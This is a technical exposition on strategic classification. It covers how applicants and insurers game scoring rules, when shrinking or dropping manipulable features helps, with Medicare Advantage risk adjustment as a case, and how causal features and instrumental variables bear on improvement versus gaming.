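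The argument can fail for threshold rules. Consider applicants who are identical on all their fixed features, half of whom would repay. A certain mark appears on the credit files of 80% of those who would repay and 40% of the others, so a lender that accepts only people with the mark is right 70% of the time. Now suppose 90% of the unmarked non-repayers and 10% of the unmarked repayers fake the mark. The lender then accepts 82% of repayers and 94% of non-repayers, and is right only 44% of the time. If it ignored the mark and treated everyone alike, it would be right 50% of the time.

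Reducing the weight doesn't help here, because a weight of 0.01 separates otherwise identical applicants just as a weight of 1 does. When the fixed features vary continuously, a smaller weight w does weaken the response, since an applicant who falls short by g has to change the feature by g/w.

People may also object to any use of a feature. In an example from *Understanding Model Selection For Learning In Strategic Environments* (Handina and Mazumdar, 2024), people report their true data as long as the learner relies only on an agreed set of features. If it uses anything more informative, they add random noise to their data, and they would add as much for a small weight as for a large one. When there is enough noise, the learner does better with the agreed set.

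Some learners can't choose each weight separately. *Ridge regression* adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the squared error, so a single number λ shrinks every weight. In the example with X_c and X_s, ridge on the old data gives weights of 1/(1 + λ) and 1/(2 + λ). Getting the weight on X_s down to ¼ takes λ = 2, which also cuts the weight on X_c to ⅓. The best compromise, at λ of about 0.85, has an error of 0.998, so almost nothing remains of the advantage over dropping. If the variance of the response strength is 20, the best ridge fit has an error of 1.05 and dropping X_s is better, although separately chosen weights would bring the error down to 0.70. (Rescaling the features to equal variance before applying the penalty would help ridge in this example.)

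Finally, if a learner knows no upper limit on how strongly people could respond, any non-zero weight on the feature has an unlimited worst-case error, and only dropping the feature guarantees a limited one. If the learner knows a limit, however high, some small weight has a lower worst-case error than dropping the feature.

### Choosing the features and a shared penalty together

Kaur and colleagues study the shared-penalty case. They argue that large public programmes can rarely redesign a predictor from scratch but can remove features and shrink weights. Their learner picks a set S of features and a penalty λ, fits ridge regression to data from before anyone responded, and never adjusts the intercept. Everyone responds by shifting their features by Kθ.

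Their benchmark is the lowest risk that any linear score with the same intercept can reach when it chooses every weight separately. No combination of S and λ can do better than this. Their main theorem states that, with the best λ, the risk exceeds the benchmark by at most

predictive loss − manipulability gain + heterogeneity gap.

The predictive loss is L(S) from above. The *manipulability gain* is Γ(all) − Γ(S), where Γ measures how much the response costs a learner that uses a given set of features:

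Γ(S) = the minimum over η of (η − θ_S)ᵀΣ_SS(η − θ_S) + (ηᵀK_SSη)².

The first part is the accuracy lost by moving the weights η away from the least-squares weights θ_S, and the second is the error that the response still causes. The gain can be negative because the weights may grow on remaining features that are also easy to manipulate.

Shrinking all the kept weights with one penalty adds at most C_H(S)·δ_H(S)² to the loss, a bound called the *heterogeneity gap*. Here δ_H(S) measures how far K_SS is from a multiple of the identity matrix, and C_H(S) grows with the weights and the response strengths.

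The manipulability gain never exceeds the predictive loss. The loss minus the gain equals the increase in the benchmark when the learner may use only S, and the benchmark is a minimum, so restricting the learner can't lower it. In this model, therefore, dropping a feature helps only if it makes the remaining features better suited to a single penalty.

In a small example that illustrates all three terms, two independent features each have variance 1 and a best weight of 1, and their response strengths are 8 and 1.

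| Score | Weight on the feature with strength 8 | Weight on the feature with strength 1 | Excess error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate weights (benchmark) | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.151 |
| Easier feature dropped, best penalty | 0 | 0.59 | 1.289 |
| Both kept, best shared penalty | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.405 |

Dropping the easier feature has a predictive loss of 1 and a manipulability gain of 0.861, so it ends up 0.139 above the benchmark. There is no heterogeneity gap, because the penalty can be set optimally for the one remaining feature. Keeping both features has no predictive loss, but using the same penalty for both adds 0.255.

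If both features had a strength of 8, keeping both would be best. The excess error would be 1.57 with both, 1.74 with one and 2 with neither. Kaur and colleagues prove that when all the kept features are equally manipulable and their costs don't interact, ridge with the right λ reaches the benchmark for that set exactly. The best separate weights η satisfy

(Σ_SS + αK_SS)η = Σ_SSθ_S, with α = 2ηᵀK_SSη.

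If K_SS is k times the identity, this is the ridge equation with λ = αk.

They also analyse two groups of independent features with unit variance, one with strength κ and the other with strength 1. δ_H is zero for any set of features from a single group and (κ − 1)/2 for any set that includes features from both. A learner can therefore keep a group of highly manipulable features if the group predicts well, and shrink their coefficients heavily.

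The theorem is much more useful for identifying what matters than as a numerical bound. For the pair with strengths 8 and 1, the formula for the heterogeneity gap gives about 19 million, whereas the true gap is 0.255. The paper's illustrations plot the exact gap.

Keeping the intercept fixed is a strong assumption, since refitting it would remove all the response error if everyone responded in the same way. But the theorem also covers a refitted intercept when responses vary, under two conditions. Each person's response matrix must be a common matrix K̄ times their own skill at gaming, as Björkegren and colleagues assumed in Kenya, and skill must be unrelated to features and outcomes. If skill has mean 1 and standard deviation s, the remaining response error is s²(θᵀK̄θ)², so the same formulas apply with K = sK̄.

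#### Proxies and the search for a good set

Dropping a manipulable feature reduces accuracy less when a correlated feature can substitute for it. One of Kaur and colleagues' examples has four features with response strengths of 8, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.5. The easiest to manipulate is also the best predictor, but it has a correlation of 0.9 with the feature of strength 1.5. The best ridge score drops it and keeps the other three. In another example, the best score for unmanipulated data gives the substitute zero weight because it adds no information beyond the manipulable feature. The best ridge score keeps the substitute anyway, and it drops the manipulable feature once that feature is easy enough to change and the two are closely enough correlated.

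Removing a feature changes the weights on the others, so ranking features one by one doesn't work. Testing every set takes too long when there are many features. Kaur and colleagues first let each feature be partly in the score, solve that easier problem approximately, and round the answer to a definite set. They then add, drop or swap single features until no such change helps. On 30 synthetic problems with 18 features and at most five kept, this method matched an exhaustive search every time. The best sets without any shrinkage had a median error 34% higher than the exhaustive search's.

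### When the assumed costs are wrong

Uncertainty about K is another reason to use smaller weights. In Kaur and colleagues' earlier example, one feature's response strength lies between 0.5 and 2.5. Halving that feature's weight instead of adjusting the intercept lowered the worst-case excess error from 1 to 41/64. Dropping the feature would leave the error at 1, because the score would then have no predictive value.

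Their other example adds a proxy with a correlation of 0.98 with the original feature and a known strength of 0.5. The best weights are 1 for the original feature and 0 for the proxy. The last row of the table, which isn't in their paper, shows the best separate weights without an intercept.

| Score | Weight on original | Weight on proxy | Worst-case excess error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old weights, intercept set for the midpoint | 1 | 0 | 1 |
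| Original dropped, no penalty | 0 | 0.98 | 0.270 |
| Both kept, λ = 1 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.240 |
| Original dropped, λ = ¼ | 0 | 0.78 | 0.172 |
| Separate weights | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.134 |

Kaur and colleagues present the decrease from 0.240 to 0.172 as a benefit of feature selection under uncertainty. That is correct for a learner with one penalty shared across features. But the last row shows that a small weight on the uncertain feature is better still, so it is the shared penalty that makes dropping the feature attractive here.

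They also bound the damage when a learner assumes K and the truth is K′. For a fixed score without an intercept, only the squared rise in scores changes. Write q = θᵀKθ and q′ = θᵀK′θ. Then q′² − q² = (q′ − q)(q′ + q), and so

|risk under K′ − risk under K| ≤ 2Mδ‖θ‖⁴,

where δ is the size of the error in the kept block of K, and M is the size of the larger of the two kept blocks. (The size of a matrix here is the most that it can stretch a vector.) Halving every weight divides this bound by 16.

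Errors about a dropped feature have no effect if its costs don't interact with those of the kept features. If they do interact, the errors can matter, as in the earlier case where applicants opened credit lines to lower their utilisation. The bound is also in terms of errors in response strengths, not costs, and a small error in a low cost can produce a large error in strength. Assuming a cost of 0.1 when the true cost is 0.05 means predicting a strength of 10 instead of 20, while the same error around a cost of 2 has a negligible effect. The bound also takes the score as given, so it doesn't show whether the learner would have chosen different features had it known the true costs.

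### Diagnoses in Medicare Advantage

The US Medicare Advantage programme, which bases insurers' payments on recorded diagnoses, has used both removal and shrinkage. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, estimates the weights on data from traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. MedPAC (2022), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, attributes the difference between the two programmes' records to how they pay. Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors by procedure, so they have little financial reason to record every diagnosis, whereas a private insurer in Medicare Advantage receives more money for each additional condition it documents.

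MedPAC also describes a real case of reweighting. If doctors in traditional Medicare leave a diagnosis out of their claims, the model attributes the cost of treating it to other variables, including age and sex. An insurer that records the diagnosis is then paid the full weight for that diagnosis on top of an age and sex payment that already includes part of the same cost.

In 2021, the average risk score was 1.26 in Medicare Advantage and 1.07 for a similar group in traditional Medicare, according to Kronick, Chua and colleagues (2025) in *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage*. They estimate that this difference produced $33 billion in extra revenue. For 2026, KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* cites a MedPAC estimate of $28 billion in extra payments due to more intense coding.

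#### What CMS removed

Under the model it introduced in 2024, CMS no longer pays insurers for three categories of condition: protein-calorie malnutrition, angina pectoris, and narrowed limb arteries that cause pain when walking. Advantmed, a vendor that lists these changes, quotes the principle behind them, which is to exclude diagnoses that leave insurers a lot of discretion or that aren't credible predictors of cost. HHS (2023), CMS's parent department, wrote that the update makes the model "less susceptible to discretionary coding" and that CMS had removed or reclassified heavily coded diagnoses before.

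According to the AAFP, the American family doctors' association, more than 2,000 diagnosis codes no longer affect payment. Some commenters feared that removing them would harm patients' health. CMS replied that most of these codes were unspecific and predicted cost poorly. If that is right, removing them reduced predictive accuracy only slightly, which is a better reason for dropping them than manipulability alone.

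CMS also gave equal weights to some related conditions, such as diabetes with and without complications. Kaur and colleagues treat this as a form of shrinkage, but it works differently from ridge. An insurer gains nothing by upgrading a patient from one diabetes code to the other, but it still gains by recording diabetes at all.

MedPAC (2024) supported the new model. It had found that the insurance contracts with the most intense coding overall also recorded the removed and equalised conditions more often. An intercept can't correct this kind of uneven response.

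#### A test on partly simulated patients

Kaur and colleagues tested their method against a proposal to exclude the ten groups of diagnoses that contribute most to the coding difference. They started with 5,000 simulated beneficiaries, whose combinations of conditions reflect a national survey in which people reported their own health without influence from insurers. Only 30 of the payment model's 115 conditions occur in the simulated data.

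The researchers took CMS's published weights as the true ones and added noise to create each person's costs. They built K from published coding differences and linked related conditions, such as different stages of kidney disease. They then tested every method under the response Kθ, with no adjustment to the intercept.

When it kept 25 of the 30 conditions, the method had about 40% lower error than ridge regression on all 30. It also beat excluding the ten groups, selecting on predictive value alone, and selecting on manipulability alone. Six of the ten groups occur in the data, and the score with 25 conditions keeps all six. Error was lowest with 20 conditions, which included only some of the six groups, but the difference from 25 conditions was tiny.

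The result on the six groups depends heavily on the researchers' decision to cut these groups' extra manipulability to a quarter after constructing the scores, "to avoid making the conclusions degenerate". Before overall scaling, this lowers the most heavily coded group's score from 1.03 to 0.28, compared with 0.03 for an ordinary condition. The researchers explain that the original scores would have mechanically favoured exclusion. The test therefore shows that a learner may want to keep heavily coded diagnoses if they are moderately manipulable, but it can't show whether real ones are.

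The 40% improvement looks odd because the five conditions that the method drops all lie outside the heavily coded groups. It may come from dropping rare conditions. In this model, a fitted weight of 1 raises the recorded share of people with an ordinary condition by at least 1.5 percentage points. That increase is small relative to the prevalence of a common condition, but it is at least 15 times the prevalence of a condition that affects one person in a thousand. Dropping a rare condition can therefore remove a lot of simulated gaming with little loss of predictive accuracy.

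The researchers also measured the error on the same 5,000 people, and with the same assumed K, that they used to choose the features and penalty. The 40% therefore measures how well the method solves the problem they posed, not how much CMS would save.

### The case for excluding heavily coded diagnoses

Richard Kronick, a former federal health policy researcher, and his co-authors proposed the exclusion. The ten groups include diabetes, heart failure, chronic lung disease, major depression and morbid obesity. According to Kaur and colleagues' summary, these groups account for almost all of the difference in measured risk between the two programmes in 2021 under the new model, while the other 100 conditions contribute little. Excluding them would therefore remove most of the known problem without CMS having to estimate K first. Kaur and colleagues also cite 2016 work by Sherri Rose in which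 a payment formula with fewer variables kept much of its predictive performance.

A score could also predict costs well on average and still reward the wrong companies. Kronick and colleagues studied 697 contracts from 193 insurers and found that one company, UnitedHealth, received 42% of the extra revenue. In an editorial summarised by Harvard Medical School, J. Michael McWilliams argues that the payment model makes insurers compete on coding instead of care and helps large insurers that are good at coding to dominate the market.

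These aims favour smaller weights, but not necessarily zero. If the effort needed to change a feature grows with the square of the change, total manipulation effort and the average overpayment are both proportional to w², while the benefit of a small weight is proportional to w. In the example with X_c and X_s, counting each unit of effort as one unit of squared error lowers the best weight from 0.25 to about 0.19. Squared error plus effort is then 0.79, compared with 1 if the learner drops X_s. Dropping a feature may be cheaper when using it has a fixed cost. For example, if CMS has to audit a diagnosis whenever it affects payment, giving the diagnosis a small weight saves nothing on audits.

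Excluding a diagnosis can also give insurers a reason to avoid patients who have it. If payments ignored heart failure, and other variables predicted its cost poorly, insurers would lose money on these patients and gain by attracting healthier ones. The model would then change who enrols rather than which diagnoses insurers record. Neither the theorem nor the simulation includes this response, which is a stronger objection to excluding a diagnosis when the condition is common and expensive.

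Another option is to keep the diagnosis and make it harder to manipulate. Kaur and colleagues suggest targeted audits and stricter reporting rules, which would raise the costs in H or make them more equal across features. Similarly, CMS proposed in 2026 to curb payments for diagnoses that insurers find by reviewing patients' charts, sometimes when no treatment was given. In WBHM's *Medicare Advantage insurers face new curbs on overcharges in Trump plan*, Kronick called the proposal mildly encouraging but suspected that insurers might eventually find a way around it.

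It is also unclear how insurers will respond to the 2024 exclusions. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026), in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, call for research on whether insurers' responses undercut the new model's goals. Based on the reweighting formula, that research could start with the diagnoses that often occur together with the removed ones and whose weights rose when CMS made the exclusions.

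## Features that change the outcome, and features nobody records

An applicant who takes a better-paid job to qualify for a loan also becomes more likely to repay it. Most of the analysis so far has ruled this out by assuming that people change their features while their outcomes stay the same.

Suppose half of a lender's applicants have high incomes. Of these, 90% repay their loans, compared with 60% of the low earners. Half of the low earners, chosen at random, then raise their income to get a loan. How many of them repay depends on why high earners repaid more often. The money may explain the whole gap, or only part of it if high earners also tend to be more careful. The last row of the table replaces income with a credential that careful people tend to hold but that doesn't make anyone more careful.

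| What the feature explains | Repayment among those who gained it | Repayment among all who now have it | Repayment overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole gap | 90% | 90% | 82.5% |
| Part of the gap | 80% | 86.7% | 80% |
| None of it (credential) | 60% | 80% | 75% |

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) measures *improvement* as the change in the average outcome when people respond to a rule. Overall repayment was 75% at first, so the first two rows show improvement and the third shows *gaming*. By the paper's definition, a response that lowers the average outcome also counts as gaming.

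For a linear score, let c list the causal effect of each feature on the outcome. When features move by Kθ, scores rise by θᵀKθ as before, but outcomes now rise by cᵀKθ. The risk becomes

PR(θ, b) = (θ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ*) + (b + (θ − c)ᵀKθ)² + σ².

*Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) splits the risk in the same way, into the error on the old data and the error in predicting how people's responses change outcomes. If changing one feature doesn't make another easier or harder to change, a feature adds to the second error only if people can change it and its weight differs from its causal effect on the outcome. Age adds nothing because people can't change it, whether or not it affects repayment. Income also adds nothing if its weight equals its effect, even when some people raise their income much more than others, because each person's raise increases their score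 and outcome by the same amount.

This changes how much error an omitted response causes. Suppose income has a weight of 1, a causal effect of 1 and a response strength of 0.5. A lender that ignores the response makes no error, because scores and outcomes rise by the same amount. A lender that predicts the rise in income but treats repayment as fixed lowers its intercept by 0.5, which makes every prediction too low and adds 0.25 to the squared error. In a location family, this lender has left out the outcome's row of the shift matrix.

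### Why good incentives need causal knowledge

Whether a rule leads to improvement depends on what it costs to change each feature, as well as on which features affect the outcome. In an example from Miller, Milli and Hardt, people improve even though the rule uses only a feature that has no effect on the outcome. Suppose an evening course leads to both a certificate and better pay, so raising both costs less than raising the certificate alone. With H = [2, −1; −1, 1] for income and the certificate, K is [1, 1; 1, 2]. A weight of 1 on the certificate then raises the certificate by 2 and income by 1, so repayment improves even though the score ignores income.

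Their main theorem concerns the search for such rules. Imagine a procedure that takes data and a cost function, and either finds a rule that brings improvement or correctly reports that none exists. Anyone who had it could work out the direction of cause and effect between two directly linked variables:

1. Treat one of the variables as the outcome.
2. Choose a cost function under which people can change only the other variable.
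3. If the procedure finds a rule, the variable that people can change is the cause. If it reports failure, it is the effect.

One call to the procedure settles the direction of each causal link. Data from passive observation generally can't do this, so the procedure must draw on causal knowledge from another source. The theorem assumes that for every cause, some change to it raises the average of its effect. This holds in a broad class of models with additive noise, but it fails if, for example, the cause changes only the spread of its effect.

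Miller, Milli and Hardt say that these are not hardness results as such, because experiments can reveal causal directions. Shavit and colleagues start from this point, because a lender that deploys several rules and records the results is already running experiments.

### Two kinds of shift

A lender that cares only about accuracy also needs to know what causes repayment, because the third column of the first table determines whom it should accept. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) separates two cases.

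If a classifier uses only features that correlate with an unrecorded cause of the outcome, people's responses to it change both the distribution of those features and their relation to the outcome. Repayment among credential holders falls from 90% to 80% because a third of them are now people who got the credential in response to the classifier and still repay at their old rate of 60%. A lender that knows the old distribution and how people respond can calculate the new repayment rate without new data.

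If the classifier uses only causal features, and these are independent of the unrecorded causes, people's responses to it change the distribution of the features but not their relation to the outcome. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*. High earners still repay 90% of the time, as in the first row, but people may move to feature values for which the lender has little data. Without independence, the relation can change too. In the second row, higher income helps people repay, but the original high earners were also more careful, so the repayment rate among high earners still falls when less careful people join them.

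The distinction affects people who follow a lender's advice. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, study what happens when rejected applicants make the changes that an explanation recommends and the institution then retrains. If the lender accepts groups with a repayment rate of at least 85%, the people who obtained the credential face rejection again after retraining, while those who raised their income still qualify. (Their one-line summary of Horowitz and Rosenfeld swaps the two kinds of shift, but their own example has them the right way round.)

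Horowitz and Rosenfeld also tested a classifier that anticipates changes in both features and outcomes.

| Accuracy | Card-fraud data | Spam data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the response | 66.7% | 75.4% |
| Anticipates features, treats outcomes as fixed | 78.4% | 84.0% |
| Anticipates both | 86.6% | 92.4% |

The records are real, but the researchers simulated the responses and generated the outcomes from a function they had fitted themselves. In the spam data, they also deliberately included a causal feature that helps up to a point and then does harm. The classifier that treated outcomes as fixed caused 7.2% of cases to go from a good outcome to a bad one, and its estimated accuracy was seven points too high.

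The method requires knowing which features are causal. Mislabelling more features reduced its accuracy only slowly, while discarding those features reduced it much faster. Higher accuracy did not mean that people were better off. In the card-fraud test, the average benefit minus effort was 0.25 under the classifier that ignored people's response and −0.48 under the one that anticipated everything.

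### When causal features alone give zero error

Improvement can make outcomes easier to predict than they were before anyone responded. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) proves that the error of a classifier that uses only causal features can fall to zero.

In one of their examples, recast here as lending, income is uniform between −1 and 1. Half of the applicants have savings that the lender can't see, and they repay if their income is at least −0.5. The others repay if their income is at least 0. The lender therefore can't tell from income alone who will repay when income is between −0.5 and 0. A credential's value is one point higher on average among applicants with savings, but the credential has no effect on repayment.

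Suppose each applicant will put in up to 0.5 units of effort to get a loan, and moving either feature by one unit takes 1 unit of effort. If the lender requires an income of at least 0 and ignores the credential, everyone in the ambiguous range raises their income to 0 and then repays, whatever their savings. Applicants with incomes below −0.5 can't reach the threshold and would not have repaid.

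| Rule | Accepted | Wrong decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income and credential, best linear rule on old data | 87.25% | 16.2% |
| Income only, threshold −0.25 | 87.5% | 18.75% |
| Income only, threshold 0 | 75% | 0% |

The middle row isn't in the paper. On the old data, every income threshold between −0.5 and 0 gives the same number of errors, so a lender that only removed the credential could easily choose −0.25 and do worse than before. The zero error comes from both the choice of features and a strict threshold.

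In this example, the first rule fails because it accepts applicants with a high credential at an income that is too low for those without savings. Góis and colleagues argue that classifiers with spurious features do badly because people waste effort on gaming, but here nobody changes the credential, since income moves the score more per unit of effort.

Using the credential reduces error when people have a smaller effort budget. At a budget of 0.2, the best linear rule using both features is wrong 6.3% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the income threshold of 0. At a budget of ⅓, both are wrong 4.2% of the time, and above that the best linear rule's weight on the credential drops abruptly to zero. The error is zero for budgets of 0.5 or more.

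#### The assumption that does the work

The theorem requires that the causal features and the hidden cause fully determine the outcome. The score behind the outcome must be continuous in the causal features, and raising them must never make the outcome worse, whatever the hidden cause. Effort must be measured by the distance that people move. The essential condition is that the hidden cause matters only in a bounded region and that everyone in that region is able to leave it. In the lending example, there must be an income at which everybody repays, and everyone whose repayment is in doubt must be able to reach it. No such income exists if illness or divorce can lead to default at any income.

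Even where the theorem applies, the strict rule rejects more people and requires more effort. In the example, a loan is worth 0.5 to an applicant. Góis and colleagues calculate that applicants are better off on average under the strict rule only if a loan they can't repay harms them by at least about 0.43.

#### When hidden causes matter everywhere

If the outcome is uncertain at every income, Góis and colleagues instead divide the expected logarithmic loss after people respond into three parts:

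- *incomplete-information error*, the loss that remains because even the best classifier for the new data can't see the hidden cause;
- *transfer error*, the loss from having trained on the old data instead of the new;
- the randomness that would remain if the lender knew everything.

A classifier that uses only causal features has no transfer error if it was optimal on the old data. Its incomplete-information error is at most the entropy of the hidden cause, which is at most 0.69 nats for a yes-or-no cause. A classifier that uses all the features has a smaller incomplete-information error, but its transfer error has no upper limit.

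That last result depends partly on the use of log loss. If a lender accepts people whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 99%, applicants adapt until their prediction is exactly 99%, and each default then adds a loss of 4.6. With a threshold of 50%, each default adds 0.69. The share of wrong decisions, by contrast, can't exceed 100% at either threshold.

The result for causal features also relies on the assumption in their model that these features are independent of the hidden cause. This assumption fails in the second row of the first table, where a lender that used only income would also have a transfer error.

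In the simulations, the classifier with all the features did much worse when the spurious feature was easy to change, and slightly better when the causal feature was. Tests on real credit records, with income as the causal feature and age as the spurious one, produced the same pattern. But the simulated applicants could change their age. If age had stayed fixed, its relation to the hidden cause would have stayed the same, and using it would have added information without any transfer error. A spurious feature is risky because people can change it. Even then, giving it a small weight can be better than dropping it, for the reasons given earlier for shrinking weights.

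### Effort that nobody records

People can often change the hidden cause, although Góis and colleagues assume that nobody can. When people can change it, the recorded features may not show whether they did.

Suppose a lender predicts how much each applicant will repay, Y, from their savings balance, X. Repayment depends on how carefully the applicant budgets, U, which the lender doesn't record. At first Y = U and X = U + e, where U and e are independent and have variance 1, so the best weight on X is ½. When the lender deploys this weight, a random half of the applicants raise their balance by 2. They might borrow the money from a relative for a week, which doesn't change U, or learn to budget more carefully, which also raises U by 2.

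| | Variance of X | Covariance of X and Y | Best weight on the new data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before anyone responds | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Borrowed money | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Better budgeting | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |

The balances have the same distribution in the last two rows, yet the lender should lower the weight in one case and raise it in the other. The lender can't distinguish these cases using a response model that describes only the recorded features, however much data it collects on those features, because doing so also requires data on outcomes.

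Labeling the balance as causal or spurious would not help either. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) points out that this label can be meaningless for features that people change only by acting on something unobserved, because the same recorded change may have a causal or a spurious root.

#### A car insurer with one blind spot

In the linear model of Shavit and colleagues, people choose actions, each action can change several features at once, and the decision-maker sees only some of those features. A score can't reward a hidden feature directly, but it can still change one by rewarding a visible feature that the same action affects.

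In the main example, an insurer sees whether a customer owns a car, drives a minivan or has a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. Only the licence and defensive driving reduce accidents, each with an effect of 1. A unit of effort on buying a new car adds 1 to car ownership and 2 to defensive driving, because people protect their investment. A unit of effort on learning to ride a motorcycle adds 1 to the licence but subtracts 2 from defensive driving, because it makes people more reckless.

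If the insurer gives the licence a weight of 1, its true causal effect, customers make one unit of effort to get it. Their scores rise by 1 and their safety falls by 1. So the rule that a weight equal to the causal effect is harmless holds only if the customers' response doesn't change hidden causes. Rewarding car ownership, which itself has no effect on accidents, improves safety by 2.

Shavit and colleagues show that the insurer can find the rule with the best outcomes without knowing any of this. It publishes a score of zero, then scores that each reward one visible feature, and compares the average outcomes. With d visible features this takes d + 1 rounds, which can run at the same time on separate groups. Here the changes in safety are 2, 0 and −1, so the best score of length 1 has weights of about 0.89 on owning a car, 0 on the minivan and −0.45 on the licence, even though the licence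 reduces accidents.

This score need not predict accidents well. Minivan drivers were safer to begin with, so the minivan helps prediction even though rewarding it makes nobody safer. The researchers' method for minimising prediction error also requires that the best score for the old data overestimate the response's effect on outcomes. Their method for recovering the causal effects works only if the decision-maker sees every feature that matters.

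### The deployed rule as an instrument

*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) shows how to recover causal effects when some causes are hidden, provided that people can't change the hidden ones. Economists often do this with an *instrument*, a variable that changes a suspected cause but has no other connection to the outcome. Harris and colleagues use the deployed rule as the instrument.

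With a single feature, let Y = cX + o, where o contains the hidden influences. People with a favourable background may have both a high X and a high o, so an ordinary regression of Y on X gives the wrong c. But if the lender varies the weight θ at random, θ is unrelated to o, and

Cov(θ, Y) / Cov(θ, X) = c.

If raising the weight increases the feature by 0.8 on average and the outcome by 0.4, then c = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. With several features, the learner regresses each feature and the outcome on the weights, then uses the coefficients to solve for each feature's effect on the outcome. This is a form of two-stage least squares.

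Harris and colleagues tested the instrument on simulated university applicants, based on the records of 1,000 real students. In the simulation, school grades affected university grades but SAT scores did not, and disadvantaged applicants started lower on everything. Ordinary regression wrongly estimated that every 100 SAT points raised university grades by about 0.05 grade points, and more data didn't help. The instrument's estimates converged to the true effects, with an error that shrank roughly as 1/√T, where T is the number of applicants.

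The rule is a valid instrument under three conditions:

- *Relevance*: changing the rule changes the features.
- *Exclusion*: the rule affects the outcome only through the recorded features.
- *Independence*: the choice of rule is unrelated to people's hidden circumstances.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lists the same conditions for instruments in general and adds that the hidden influence must enter the outcome as a separate term, as o does here.

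#### How the conditions fail

Relevance fails for every fixed feature. No scoring rule changes anyone's age, so this method can't reveal the effect of age on repayment, but the lender can leave age in o and still estimate the effects of the manipulable features. Relevance also fails if people don't know the rule. Nor can the method separate two features that always move together, such as the number of credit lines and the total limit when one determines the other.

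A weak response makes the estimate noisy. With one feature, the standard error is about s/(kτ√T), where s is the standard deviation of o, k is the response strength and τ is the standard deviation of the weights the lender tries. If s = 1, k = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the standard error with T = 10,000 applicants is 0.2, which is too large to detect most plausible effects.

Exclusion fails when people change a hidden cause of the outcome. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their instrument is invalid in Shavit and colleagues' model for this reason. In the savings example, rewarding the balance leads people to budget better, which raises the balance and repayment equally, so the instrument gives an effect of 1. The true effect of the balance is zero, because raising it with borrowed money would not improve repayment. A lender can still use the estimate to predict what will happen if it rewards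 the balance, as long as people keep responding in the same way.

Exclusion also fails if the score determines the terms of the loan. A rule that gives an applicant a lower score may raise their interest rate and so make default more likely, without changing any feature.

A lender has the most control over the independence condition, because it can assign rules at random. The condition fails if the lender tightens its rule whenever a recession is coming.

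Random assignment isn't enough, however, if the lender sees repayment only for the people it accepts. *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* (2023) shows that the rule is then no longer a valid instrument. Most people accepted under a strict rule started from a strong position and probably have favourable hidden circumstances too, which is less often true under a more lenient rule. The rule and the hidden circumstances are therefore related among accepted applicants even if they are unrelated among all applicants. One remedy is to lend to a small random sample of applicants regardless of their scores and estimate the effects from that sample alone, though the lender would bear the extra defaults.
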